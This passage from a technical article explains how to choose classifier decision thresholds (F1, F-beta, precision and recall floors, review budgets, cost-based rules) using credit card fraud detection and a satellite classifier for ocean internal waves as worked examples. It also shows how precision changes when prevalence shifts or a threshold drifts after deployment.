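which here is 250/350, or 0.714. Flagging one more payment with a fraud probability of p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, since the total number of frauds stays the same. As with a student's average mark, the result goes up only if the new entry is higher than the current average, so 2p has to exceed the current F1. The bank should therefore keep flagging, from the highest score down, while p is more than half the F1 it has reached. This gives

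**threshold for the best F1 = best F1 / 2**

In the example the threshold is 0.357, which lies between the scores of groups B and C.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the rule for calibrated scores in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Under their theorem, a transaction with an uncalibrated score should be flagged if the true odds of fraud at that score are at least frauds caught / (frauds caught + frauds missed + false alarms). In the example, that is 125/225, or odds of 0.556, which equal a probability of 0.357.

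For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5. It can be very low if the model is poor. A model with no predictive power would give every payment in the public card data a score of 0.00173, the overall fraud rate. Flagging every payment gives an F1 of 0.00345, and half of that is just below 0.00173, so F1 is highest when the bank blocks every payment. Lipton and colleagues warn of this in a study of 26,853 subject labels for medical articles. If the model has lost the features that predict a rare label, tuning F1 separately for each label attaches the rare label to a great many articles. Similarly, a bank that tuned F1 separately for each shop could end up blocking all payments at the shops where its model predicts fraud worst.

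The best threshold for F1 also depends on the other payments in the batch. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.1 is flagged if it is the most suspicious of the day. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same payment is not flagged.

### The rule on real fraud scores

Musayev tuned thresholds for F1 on the public card data, so we can test the rule. The last column gives the average and standard deviation over five test rounds.

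| Model | Best F1 | Half of it | Threshold found by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.859 | 0.43 | 0.42 ± 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.38 | 0.12 ± 0.08 |
| Random forest with SMOTE | 0.838 | 0.42 | 0.73 ± 0.04 |
| Gradient boosting with SMOTE | 0.842 | 0.42 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Neural network with SMOTE | 0.820 | 0.41 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

The rule works well for the untreated random forest, but the threshold varied so much between rounds that a match to within 0.01 is partly luck. The exact value matters little here, since the default of 0.5 did just as well.

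The other models do not fit the rule because their scores are not calibrated probabilities. If the rule holds, about 38% of the payments that logistic regression scored at 0.12 were frauds, so those scores were much too low. SMOTE instead makes scores too high. Full balancing should add 6.4 to the log odds, which would move a threshold of 0.42 to 0.998. The tuned thresholds imply a shift of about 4.4 for gradient boosting, 4.5 for the neural network and only 1.3 for the random forest. These shifts also include any errors the models would have made without SMOTE, but they agree with the evidence that SMOTE moves the scores of tree models less than the formula predicts.

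*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a distorted score can still reach the best possible F1 if it ranks payments in the order of their true fraud probabilities. The distortion only moves the threshold. A bank can therefore find its F1 threshold by searching on held-out data, then check calibration by comparing that threshold with half the F1 it achieves. A large gap means that the scores near the threshold are not accurate probabilities.

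Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is less useful for this. Across the 45 other tasks, Musayev found almost no correlation (−0.09) between it and the F1 gained by tuning. It averages over all items, and when positives are rare, nearly all items score far below any threshold the bank would choose.

### The cost ratio implied by F1

A bank that sets its threshold at t is indifferent about a payment whose chance of fraud is exactly t, which makes sense only if one missed fraud is as bad as (1 − t)/t false alarms. Doctors use the same ratio in a measure called net benefit. At the random forest's threshold of 0.43, a missed fraud counts as only 1.3 false alarms. Few banks would agree with that ratio, since a review costs a few euros and a fraud can cost hundreds.

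Under the half-F1 rule, the exchange rate is 2/F1 − 1, so it depends on the quality of the model. It is 1.3 for the random forest and 1.6 for logistic regression, and it would be 5.9 for a model with an F1 of 0.29, even though the bank loses the same amount from a missed fraud in all three cases. Lipton and colleagues point out that in ordinary cost-based decisions the exchange rate is a constant set by the costs.

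F-beta lets the operator shift the balance with a number β, where values above 1 favour recall and values below 1 favour precision:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × frauds caught / (payments flagged + β² × all frauds)

The student's-average argument also applies to F-beta, with 1 + β² in place of 2, so the best threshold is the best F-beta divided by 1 + β². In the invented day, flagging groups A to C gives the best F2, 0.74, and a threshold of 0.15. Flagging group A alone gives the best F0.5, 0.79, and a threshold of 0.63. The best threshold for F2 is never above 0.2, so maximizing F2 treats a missed fraud as at least as bad as four false alarms. Treating a missed fraud as 99 times as bad as a false alarm would need a β of almost 10 with a perfect detector.

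Holzmann and Klar (2024) tested the F-beta rule more cleanly with simulations in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*. They drew 100,000 items from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, fitted a logistic regression, which suits such data, and searched for the threshold with the best F1.5. Then they made positives rarer while keeping both distributions the same.

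| Prevalence | Best F1.5 | Threshold by the rule | Threshold found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.794 | 0.244 | 0.250 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.640 | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.540 | 0.166 | 0.179 | 0.61 |
| 2.5% | 0.444 | 0.137 | 0.135 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.344 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.43 |

The rule is accurate to within about 0.01 throughout. Holzmann and Klar are more concerned about the fall in recall in the last column. The positives are just as easy to recognise in every row, yet the threshold with the best F1.5 catches 87% of them in the top row and 43% in the bottom row. For F0.5, recall falls from 61% to 18%. They show that, for data of this kind, recall at the threshold with the best F-beta falls towards zero as positives become rarer, and they propose a modified F-score that prevents this.

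The fall in recall is not always a fault. If each error has a fixed cost, the best threshold on the true probability is also fixed, and fewer positives reach it as they become rarer. At a constant threshold of 0.25, recall in this simulation would fall even faster than with F1.5. At 1% prevalence, the modified F-score keeps recall at 76%, but by the odds identity only about 7% of the items it flags are positive, compared with about 24% for F1.5. The criticism is strongest when the researcher who collected the data chose the class ratio, because the threshold then depends on a number unrelated to live use.

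F1 can also mislead when it ranks models. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, show that at a given prevalence, F-beta puts classifiers in order of

recall / (false-positive rate + β² × prevalence odds)

while precision puts them in order of recall / false-positive rate. The extra term vanishes as positives become rarer, and every F-beta then ranks models by precision alone. How rare they have to be depends on the models. With a false-positive rate of 0.02 and a prevalence of 0.1%, the extra term is too small to matter for F1. The random forest on the card data has a false-positive rate of about 0.00016 at a precision of 0.90. The prevalence odds are ten times that, so its F1 still depends heavily on recall.

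The extra term also explains why the threshold with the higher F1 changed with prevalence in the earlier example, which compared a lower threshold (recall 0.80, false-positive rate 0.02) with a higher one (0.50 and 0.002). Their Fβ scores tie at β = 0.73 when prevalence is 5% and at β = 5.3 when it is 0.1%. The lower threshold has the higher F1 only if the tie is below β = 1, as it is at 5%. Piérard and colleagues propose choosing β so that the resulting ranking of models is halfway between the rankings by precision and by recall, measured in swaps of neighbouring models. For 16 entries in a medical imaging contest, this gave a β of 0.43. This β is useful for a leaderboard, but it depends on which models entered and doesn't account for what a bank's errors cost.

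### A floor on precision

A bank may promise that at least 90% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent. The best threshold is then the one with the highest recall that still meets this precision floor. With calibrated scores, the expected precision is the average score of the flagged payments, so the threshold lies below the floor. In the invented day, the bank can flag group B under a floor of 0.80, where only 60% of payments are frauds, because the higher fraud rate in group A keeps overall precision at or above the floor. With a floor of 0.90, the bank can flag only group A, and recall is 0.475.

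Musayev reports the highest recall each model could reach on the card data with precision of at least 0.90. A bank that chose its threshold on earlier data might fall slightly short.

| Model | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | Recall at precision ≥ 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.847 | 0.819 |
| Random forest with SMOTE | 0.979 | 0.837 | 0.776 |
| Neural network with SMOTE | 0.961 | 0.823 | 0.740 |
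| Gradient boosting with SMOTE | 0.972 | 0.792 | 0.633 |
| Logistic regression | 0.973 | 0.754 | 0.342 |

Random forest and logistic regression have the same AUC, but at this precision the forest catches more than twice as many frauds. At its recall, the forest would catch about 403 of all 492 frauds with at most 45 false alarms, or 0.016% of the honest payments. The comparison covers only the far left edge of the ROC plot, which contributes almost nothing to the AUC.

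McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, rewrite both areas in a way that explains the difference. The AUC is 1 minus the share of honest payments that score higher than a fraud, averaged over all frauds. An AUC of 0.973 means that, on average, 2.7% of honest payments score above a fraud, and a few badly ranked frauds can account for all of that 2.7%. For example, a model that put 5.4% of the frauds at random places in the list and the rest at the very top would also have an AUC of 0.973.

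The area under the precision-recall curve divides each share by the share of all payments that score above that fraud, which gives much more weight to the top of the list. If an honest payment ranks first and a fraud second, swapping them raises the area on the card data by about 0.001. If an honest payment ranks 1,000th and the 450th fraud is just below it, swapping them raises the area by about 0.0000009. Both swaps raise the AUC by the same tiny amount.

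Correcting a higher-scoring mistake usually adds more to the precision-recall area than correcting a lower-scoring one. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, but there are exceptions. If a list starts with ten honest payments, then has ten frauds, one honest payment and one fraud, correcting the lower mistake adds more, because precision is higher there. Such lists can occur in practice if a few odd but honest payments get the highest scores.

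McDermott and colleagues mainly dispute the common advice to prefer the precision-recall area whenever positives are rare. The online textbook *Fraud Detection Handbook* gives that advice for fraud in its chapter *Threshold-free metrics*. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the choice should depend on where mistakes matter, and recommend the precision-recall area if false alarms are the worse error, and the AUC if missed positives are worse or if nobody yet knows which is worse.

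The card data support the first part of this. In the table, precision-recall area ranks the five models in the same order as recall at the precision floor, and AUC does not. But the gap between random forest and logistic regression is only 0.09 in precision-recall area, compared with 0.48 in recall at the floor. A bank that has already set its precision floor should compare models by recall at that floor.

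The precision-recall area can also favour groups in which positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. They made repeated small changes to the ranking and kept those that most improved either AUC or the precision-recall area. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking in both groups. Selecting by the precision-recall area mainly improved it in the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the 1% group's ranking worse. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and clearest where the groups differed most in prevalence. A bank that picks its model by precision-recall area may neglect fraud in regions where fraud is rare.

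### A fixed number of reviews

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) emphasise in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that investigators can check only a small set of payments in time. If the team can review k payments a day, the bank flags the k payments with the highest scores, and the threshold is the lowest score among them.

The natural measure is precision among those k, averaged over days. With 250 reviews, the bank in the example checks groups A to C and finds 155 frauds, a precision of 0.62. Recall is precision × k / number of frauds, so 100 reviews could never find more than half of the 200 frauds. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* recommends counting cards instead of payments, because an investigator who contacts a cardholder checks all the recent payments on the card. Ten suspicious payments on one stolen card then count as one alert. Otherwise, a few stolen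 cards could fill the list and make the precision look better than it is.

Researchers sometimes use a similar rule to compare models that have no natural threshold. *VAE-Inf* (2026) flags the top 0.17% of card payments because 0.17% are fraudulent. The number of flagged payments then equals the number of frauds, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. A bank cannot copy this rule exactly because it does not know today's fraud rate until customers report the frauds.

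### The cheapest decision

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a simple principle, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If a false alarm costs C_FP, a missed fraud costs C_FN and correct decisions cost nothing, then flagging a payment with fraud probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through costs p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

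**p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

The scikit-learn tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses German credit data in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. If the predicted probabilities are calibrated, the bank should refuse anyone with more than a 1/6 chance of being a bad borrower.

Elkan also proved a rule for changing the share of negatives in the training data so that a standard classifier makes the lowest-cost decisions. The undersampling formula gives the same result. If the bank keeps a share β of the honest payments, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of β/(1 + β), so setting β = C_FP/C_FN makes 0.5 the right threshold. Balancing the card data and leaving the threshold at 0.5 therefore treats a missed fraud as costing 578 times as much as a false alarm.

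Frauds differ widely in size, so one cost for all of them is too crude. Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2013), in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, let a missed fraud cost the amount of the payment. Any flagged payment costs one review, whether or not it is a fraud. The bank should then review a payment when

**probability of fraud × amount ≥ cost of a review**

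At a review cost of 5, the threshold is 10% for a payment of 50 and 0.5% for a payment of 1,000. Elkan's formula gives the same thresholds. Catching a fraud of 50 saves 45 after subtracting the review cost, and 5/(5 + 45) is 10%.

Correa Bahnsen and colleagues tested the rule on data from a large European card processor. From 80 million payments in 2012, they selected a group of 750,000 with an unusually high fraud rate of 0.467%. They trained on January to October and tested on November and December, when 600 frauds cost 148,562 euros, or about 248 euros each. A review cost 2.50 euros in their main test, so a perfect detector would have cost 1,500 euros in reviews.

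| Decision rule | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold of 0.5 | 47,669 | 59,157 |
| Threshold tuned for cost on the training data | 45,504 | 87,127 |
| Missed fraud always costs 100 reviews | 67,977 | 95,190 |
| Missed fraud costs its amount | 58,165 | 45,472 |
| Same, with scores corrected for undersampling | 36,634 | 48,915 |

The best result was a 23% cut in the random forest's cost. Recall was almost 25% lower than with the tuned threshold, but the total cost was 8,870 euros lower because the detected frauds were larger. The rules ranked similarly for the random forest at review costs of 1 and 5 euros, with the corrected version cheapest each time. A threshold tuned on the training data performed very badly for logistic regression, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

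Their conclusion that a fixed cost ratio does badly is less secure. The average fraud cost 99 times as much as a review, so the ratio of 100 was about right on average. But the models had learned from balanced data, which inflated their scores, and the researchers did not try the fixed ratio with corrected scores. On the inflated scores, a threshold of 1% corresponds to a true fraud probability of about 0.005%, so the bank would have reviewed far too many payments. Using the payment amounts lowered the cost for both models on the same inflated scores, so the amounts matter, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

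The same arithmetic may explain why the model with the best F1 saved almost no money compared with using no model. Its training data was 5% fraud, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true fraud probability of about 8%. For models trained on balanced data, a score of 0.5 corresponds to 0.46%, much closer to the threshold of about 1% that suits a fraud of 248 euros. Those models had a lower F1 but led to far lower costs.

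*Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* (Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways to calibrate the scores before applying the minimum-cost rule. Calibration reduced the losses further, and training on the full data was significantly better than undersampling. The card processor was then building the method into its own system.

*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* proposes probability estimates that are deliberately too high when underestimating a risk costs more than overestimating it. The method refits the model on many random resamples of the data and, if underestimates cost five times as much as overestimates, takes roughly the 83rd percentile of the estimates. A bank should not combine this with a cost-based threshold that reflects the same losses, because that would count the cost of missed fraud twice.

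The costs themselves are the weak point. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* describes them as complex, "if not impossible, to determine", and suggests precision among the top k instead. A review is also not the only cost of a false alarm. Wallny (2022), in *False Positives in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, notes that many customers use a card less after a wrongful refusal, which earlier cost calculations had ignored. If each wrongful refusal loses the bank an extra L, the threshold becomes

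(review cost + L) / (amount + L)

Adding an L of 20 to a review cost of 5 raises the threshold from 10% to 36% for a payment of 50, and from 0.5% to 2.5% for a payment of 1,000. Even rough estimates of these costs are better than the 1.3 to 1 cost ratio that F1 happens to imply.

### When the fraud rate doubles

Suppose the number of frauds on the invented day doubles to 400, while the honest payments stay the same and frauds look as they did before. The odds of fraud then double in every group. Group B now has 60 frauds and 20 honest payments, so its fraud probability rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The probability rises from 0.30 to 0.46 in group C and from 0.05 to 0.095 in group D. The money rule in the table is calculated with every payment worth 80 and each review costing 5.

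| Goal | Flagged before | Frauds caught before | Flagged after | Frauds caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 150 | 125 | 405 | 310 |
| Precision of at least 0.90 | 100 | 95 | 275 | 250 |
| 250 reviews a day | 250 | 155 | 250 | 231 |
| Lowest cost | 250 | 155 | 930 | 360 |

The best F1 rises from 0.71 to 0.77, so the F1 threshold on corrected scores rises from 0.36 to 0.39. If the bank keeps using the old scores, it has to lower the threshold to 0.24. The bank therefore has to search for the threshold again, or correct the scores and recalculate the best F1.

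With a precision floor, the bank can lower its threshold to flag group B, since A and B together now have a precision of 0.91. Keeping the old threshold would still meet the floor but miss frauds that the bank could now catch. If fraud becomes rarer, precision at the same threshold can fall below the floor. For example, if precision is 0.90 and the fraud rate halves, precision falls to 0.82.

The team with 250 reviews doesn't need to recalculate anything. Although its precision rises from 0.62 to 0.93, it misses 169 frauds instead of 45. The cut-off has moved up from group C into group B, and lowering it again would require more investigators.

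The lowest-cost threshold on the true probability is still 5/80, or 6.25%, because the costs have not changed. The scores need prior correction, which doubles their odds. Equivalently, the bank can keep the old scores and lower the threshold to 3.2%. Either way, group D is now worth reviewing. Without either adjustment, the day's cost would be 9,225 instead of 7,850.

The bank can notice the change before customers report the frauds. The old F1 threshold used to flag 150 payments a day and now flags 275. With a recall of 0.625 and a false-positive rate of 0.00025, the formula for estimating prevalence from the share of flagged items gives a fraud rate of 0.4%. But fraudsters also change their methods, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues stress. If the 200 extra frauds used a new trick and all landed in group E, the bank would still flag 150 payments, and the formula would still give 0.2%. The bank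 would then discover the change only from new labels, which could come from customers' complaints or from reviews of a random sample of low-scoring payments.

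## Ocean waves in satellite images: a balanced test and a stream with one positive in twenty

Unlike missed fraud, which bank customers report, waves that a classifier misses in satellite images go unreported. The Internal Waves Service team therefore had to build its classifier without knowing how common waves were in its images. It trained and tested the classifier on equal numbers of images with and without waves. In use, only about one image in twenty contained a wave, and precision was about a quarter of the test figure.

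Internal solitary waves travel along the boundary between lighter and denser layers of ocean water. They can be more than 100 metres high and are a hazard to submarines and offshore structures. At the surface they leave bands of rougher and smoother water that show up on radar. The service, run by the Atlantic International Research Centre in the Azores, collects Sentinel-1 satellite radar images that each cover 20 by 20 kilometres. It holds over 1.7 million of the roughly 17 million images in the archive. A small neural network scores each image, and oceanographers confirm or reject the ones it flags.

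### From gathering examples to saving experts' time

At first the service had few confirmed waves to train on, so the team set a low threshold to find as many as possible. In the spring of 2026 it had 2,500 confirmed waves. Pinelo, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing an operational inference pipeline for internal solitary wave detection*, called a missed wave "permanent data loss" because no expert looks at the images that the classifier rejects. Experts do see false alarms, and correct them before they enter the dataset.

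By late June the team had 6,868 confirmed waves and 126,742 images that experts had confirmed as empty, and the experts' time had become the scarce resource. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, therefore put precision first and only require recall to stay at or above 0.80. They expect the goal to change again, towards F1, as false alarms and missed waves become closer to equally harmful.

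The new goal depends on being able to find missed waves later, because the time an expert spends on an empty image can't be recovered. The satellites return to the same places every 12 days, and the service rescans its whole archive with each new model. A small network makes rescanning fast. In the spring benchmarks, one processed 17 million images in 1.4 hours, while a much larger competitor needed 7.7 days.

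The satellite sees the same place again after 12 days, but by then the wave has gone. These repeat passes are enough for a map of where waves occur, but a record of individual waves depends on the rescans. A rescan recovers a missed wave only if the new model detects it. In the team's development data, a recall of 0.80 meant missing 173 of 865 waves, and every model the team had tried missed 34 of those. Rescanning with any of those models would therefore have left about a fifth of the misses undetected. False alarms have some use, because the service keeps the rejected images as training negatives.

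### A floor on recall

To meet a recall floor of 0.80, the operator chooses the highest threshold that at least 80% of known positives reach. This calculation uses only the positives, so under label shift the same raw-score threshold remains correct when prevalence changes. In the card example, the raw-score thresholds for F1, precision and cost all changed when fraud doubled.

A recall floor can lead to many false alarms for the last few positives, because it sets no limit on false alarms. In the card example, flagging groups A to C gave a recall of 0.775. To meet a floor of 0.80, the bank would also have to flag group D, which means 500 more reviews to catch 25 more frauds.

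Setting the threshold accurately also takes many positives. With 865 waves, sampling error on a recall of 0.80 is about 2.7 percentage points either way, so a threshold that just meets the floor on the development data may give a recall below it on new data. The team's threshold happened to give a recall of 0.827 on the final test. An operator who must not fall below the floor should aim a few points above it.

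### Restating precision at another prevalence

The old model used a threshold of 0.5. On a balanced test, its precision was 0.794 and its recall was 0.964. In use, measured against the experts' verdicts, its precision was 0.192 and its recall was 0.963.

The odds identity predicts most of this fall. Precision odds on the balanced test were 0.794/0.206 = 3.85. The prevalence odds were 1, so recall was 3.85 times the false-positive rate, which must have been 0.964/3.85 = 0.25. The model was flagging a quarter of all empty images. At 5% prevalence the odds are 1/19, so the precision odds become 3.85/19 = 0.20, and precision is 0.17. The two steps combine into one formula:

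**precision odds in use = precision odds on the test × (prevalence odds in use / prevalence odds on the test)**

The measured 0.192 is a little higher than 0.17. Experts looked first at the images most likely to contain waves, so the share of images with waves was probably higher among those reviewed than in the full stream. A share of 5.8% instead of 5% would explain the whole gap. Or the false-positive rate on the reviewed images may have been 0.21 instead of 0.25. Pinelo and colleagues regard 0.192 as optimistic for the full stream.

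Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula with a detector that searched stock index futures prices for the jumps that follow official economic announcements. They could check every detection against official release calendars. The detector accepted a time window if the price moved within two minutes by more than ten times its normal one-second movement. Random drift alone is enough to pass this test in 36% of windows.

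| Where the detector searched | Share of windows with an announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Days of Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 1.00 |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 82% | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 0.183 |

The formula gives a precision of 0.177 on the third group, whereas averaging the detector's results on the first two would have suggested 0.955. The Federal Reserve days cannot test for false alarms because every item in them is positive, so even a detector that accepts everything has perfect precision.

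Restating precision for a different class ratio can also change which classifier looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. At 1% prevalence, the single detector's precision is 0.565 and the ensemble's is only 0.128, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher. With balanced classes, the same rates give precisions of 0.99 and 0.94, a gap readers could easily overlook.

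The wave team's spring paper has the same weakness. Its balanced test had 2,930 images of each class, and a larger network than the one later in use flagged 2,785 of the wave images and 148 of the empty ones, a precision of 0.95. At 5% prevalence, precision falls to 0.50. In September 2026 a referee in the public review of *Choosing an operational inference pipeline for internal solitary wave detection* asked whether the team had tested the models at a realistic class ratio. The team replied that it had not, because the archive had been too small at the time to establish the live rate. But precision can be calculated for any assumed prevalence, so the paper could have reported 0.82 at 20%, 0.50 at 5% and 0.16 at 1%. This would have warned readers of the problem even before the live rate was known.

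### Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.80

The quickest remedy was a higher threshold. On the images that experts had reviewed, the change had the following effect.

| Threshold | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26,472 | 0.963 | 0.192 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 6,193 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.59 |

The higher threshold spared the experts 20,279 false alarms but missed roughly 940 more waves, about one for every 21 false alarms avoided. That is worthwhile if most misses are recoverable. The higher threshold also lowered recall almost to the required minimum, and more than half of the flagged images still contained no waves. No threshold on this model could reach the team's long-term target, an F1 of 0.95. Any further gain in precision had to come from a model that ranked the images better.

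### Why a realistic training ratio did not help

The model had learned from balanced classes, but only one in twenty images in the stream showed a wave, so the obvious fix was to retrain it at that ratio. Pinelo and colleagues tried this in a factorial experiment, varying the class ratio in training and the number of different empty images, both separately and in combination.

Balancing the classes usually also reduces the number of different empty images used in training. The training data held 4,466 waves and 81,104 empty images, so ordinary undersampling to 1:1 would discard about 95% of the empty images. A balanced training run can still use most of them, for example by drawing a fresh sample of them on each pass through the data.

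Using more varied negatives raised precision by 0.045 at a recall of 0.80, while moving the training ratio towards the live ratio lowered it by 0.026. The best combination, a balanced ratio with varied negatives, reached a precision of 0.832. This is consistent with the evidence from card fraud that undersampling harms the ranking mainly by discarding data. However, the experiment covered only one task and one type of network, and the loss of 0.026 is only slightly larger than the 0.021 the team required to count a difference as real.

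Prior correction and calibration could not have helped either. To catch 80% of the waves, the experts have to review the images from the highest score down to a certain point, and precision is the share of those images that contain waves. It therefore depends on the order of the images, which prior correction doesn't change. For example, the team later chose a threshold of 0.935 for its new model, which is equivalent to odds of 14.4. Correcting from balanced classes to 5% prevalence divides the odds by 19, which gives odds of 0.76, or a score of 0.43. The images above 0.935 before the correction are the same ones above 0.43 after it.

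The correction makes the threshold easier to interpret. If the corrected scores are true probabilities, an image at the threshold has a 43% chance of containing a wave, so the service is treating a missed wave as about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For the old model at a threshold of 0.80, the same calculation gives 4.75 times as bad. Like F1, a recall floor implies a different ratio for each model.

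The argument about order may not hold exactly for isotonic regression, which can give the same score to images ranked next to each other. It also assumes the same correction for every image. Internal waves are concentrated in places such as the South China Sea and the Amazon shelf, so a separate prior correction for each region would change the order and could raise precision. But it would also push down images from places with no known waves, where discoveries would be most valuable to the service. The argument does not cover retraining either, because a retrained model can order the images differently, so the experiment is the only evidence against training at a realistic ratio.

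The team then doubled the network's width, which raised precision at the recall floor from 0.832 to 0.868. Widening it further brought no clear gain. Changing the step that turns a map of local features into one score then raised precision to 0.924. The old network averaged over the whole image, and the new one gives more weight to the strongest responses. This helped with a recurring look-alike, a banded surface pattern probably caused by sea ice or wind. Of 40 persistent false alarms, the wide network flagged about 36 on average and the new version about 21.

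### Three numbers for one model

Pinelo and colleagues propose that developers report three results for a classifier at a single threshold:

- its performance on a balanced test
- its performance on a test with the prevalence expected in use
- its performance in live use, judged by experts

For the test at 5% prevalence, the team set aside 30,740 images, 1,537 with waves, before developing the new model. They stored the images off-site with a checksum for each file, chose the threshold of 0.935 on other data, and published the scoring script, then ran it once. The model flagged 1,271 of the images with waves and 100 of the 29,203 without.

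| Model | Balanced test | Test at 5% prevalence | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, threshold 0.5: precision | 0.794 | 0.17 (by the formula) | 0.192 |
| Old, threshold 0.5: recall | 0.964 | 0.964 (by the formula) | 0.963 |
| New, threshold 0.935: precision | 0.996 | 0.927 | 0.794 |
| New, threshold 0.935: recall | 0.827 | 0.827 | |

The new model's live precision coincidentally matches the old model's precision on the balanced test. The team left the old model's middle cells empty, but their values can be calculated with the formula.

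Balanced and realistic tests can lead to different decisions. The team had set an interim F1 target of 0.90. The new model meets it on the balanced test (0.904) but not at 5% prevalence (0.874), even though it flags the same images at the same threshold.

In principle, the first two columns contain the same information, since both follow from recall and the false-positive rate, but in practice rounding destroys it. Rounded to two decimals, the balanced precision is 1.00, which is compatible with any precision from 0.91 upwards at 5% prevalence. Reporting the false-positive rate, here 0.0034, or the raw counts avoids this problem and lets readers calculate precision for their own prevalence.

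Of the three results, only the live one tests the prediction. The team published the 0.927 figure in July 2026, before the new model was in use, and later added the live precision of 0.794. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because the 0.927 comes from 1,371 flagged images and is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

The sealed test was probably too easy, for a reason unrelated to prevalence. Its images were new but came from the same places as the training data. The look-alike pattern recurs at the same sites on successive satellite passes, so a model can learn to reject it at those sites and still misclassify it elsewhere. The team has a stricter split that keeps whole sites out of training, but did not use it for these results.

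The test also used only images on which the reviewers had agreed. In the spring dataset, experts marked 4,640 images as inconclusive, more than the roughly 4,200 with a clear verdict. A live stream includes difficult images like these, and a classifier will sometimes flag them.

### The same threshold ten days later

Before deploying the new model, the team tested it on 11,843 more images that experts had judged in roughly the ten days after the sealed test set was fixed. The threshold stayed at 0.935.

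| | Sealed test | Later images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| False-positive rate | 0.0034 | 0.010 |
| Precision at 5% prevalence | 0.927 | 0.810 |

Over the 1.7 million images in the catalogue, this is the difference between about 5,500 false alarms and about 16,000.

The ranking got somewhat worse, although Pinelo and colleagues describe it as intact and only the threshold as out of date. The AUC barely moved, but the share of random pairs in which the empty image scores higher than the wave nearly doubled, from 0.7% to 1.3%. Average precision, a measure of the area under the precision-recall curve, also fell, from 0.944 to 0.890, so no new threshold could restore all the lost precision.

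A simple model shows how a threshold can fail while the AUC barely changes. Suppose the scores of empty images and of waves form two bell curves of equal width that give an AUC of 0.993. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.0034 lies 2.7 standard deviations above the mean score of empty images. If the empty-image scores then rise by 0.38 standard deviations, the false-positive rate rises to 0.010, but the AUC falls only to 0.986. If the wave scores also rise by the same amount, the AUC does not change.

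The team checked whether a different prevalence could explain the loss. Precision stayed between 0.771 and 0.837 over prevalences that the formula puts at about 4% to 6%. But under label shift, prevalence cannot affect the false-positive rate, so the empty images must have become harder. This could have happened without any change in the ocean over the ten days. The later images are those the experts judged later, and experts work through a queue sorted by model confidence, so they may have been looking at more confusing images that week.

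Two other studies from autumn 2026 found thresholds that failed in use, in opposite directions. Ships broadcast their identity by radio, and *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes a system that detects impostors from small peculiarities of each transmitter. A threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate gave 20.9% when the researchers reused it at least ten days later, although the ranking of scores held up. When they reset the threshold using the first 4.7 hours of a 30-hour recording, the false alarm rate on the remaining traffic fell to 5.3%, and the system detected 88.8% of the unknown ships. Resetting the threshold required only signals from known ships, which are easy to get.

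*X-LocVul* (2026) tested a detector of security flaws in C and C++ programs. On later code, with a threshold fixed in advance, the detector found none of the flaws in any of five runs, although its AUC was 0.78. Almost all the scores had fallen below the threshold, and the false-positive rate was 0.0002. The detector's ranking had also worsened, so a new threshold would have solved only part of the problem.

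Pinelo and colleagues recommend regularly checking the wave service's threshold against recent images, and they suggest adjusting it with prior correction and calibration. Prior correction only accounts for a change in prevalence, so it would not be suitable if the scores of the empty images have shifted. The service would then need recently labelled images instead. Setting a recall floor requires labelled images that contain waves, and only one image in twenty does.

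### What a reviewed pool can and cannot show

After the new model went live, its AUC on the images that experts reviewed was 0.933, compared with 0.993 on the sealed test. A change in prevalence alone cannot explain this drop, because label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. Precision on the reviewed images was 0.794, compared with 0.927 on the sealed test at an assumed prevalence of 5%. This comparison understates the decline, because 18.6% of the reviewed images contained waves. At that prevalence, the recall and false-positive rate from the sealed test would give a precision of 0.98.

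In the live result, the precision odds were 3.85 and the prevalence odds were 0.229, so recall was about 17 times the false-positive rate, compared with 242 times on the sealed test. At 5% prevalence, the same ratio would give a precision of about 0.47.
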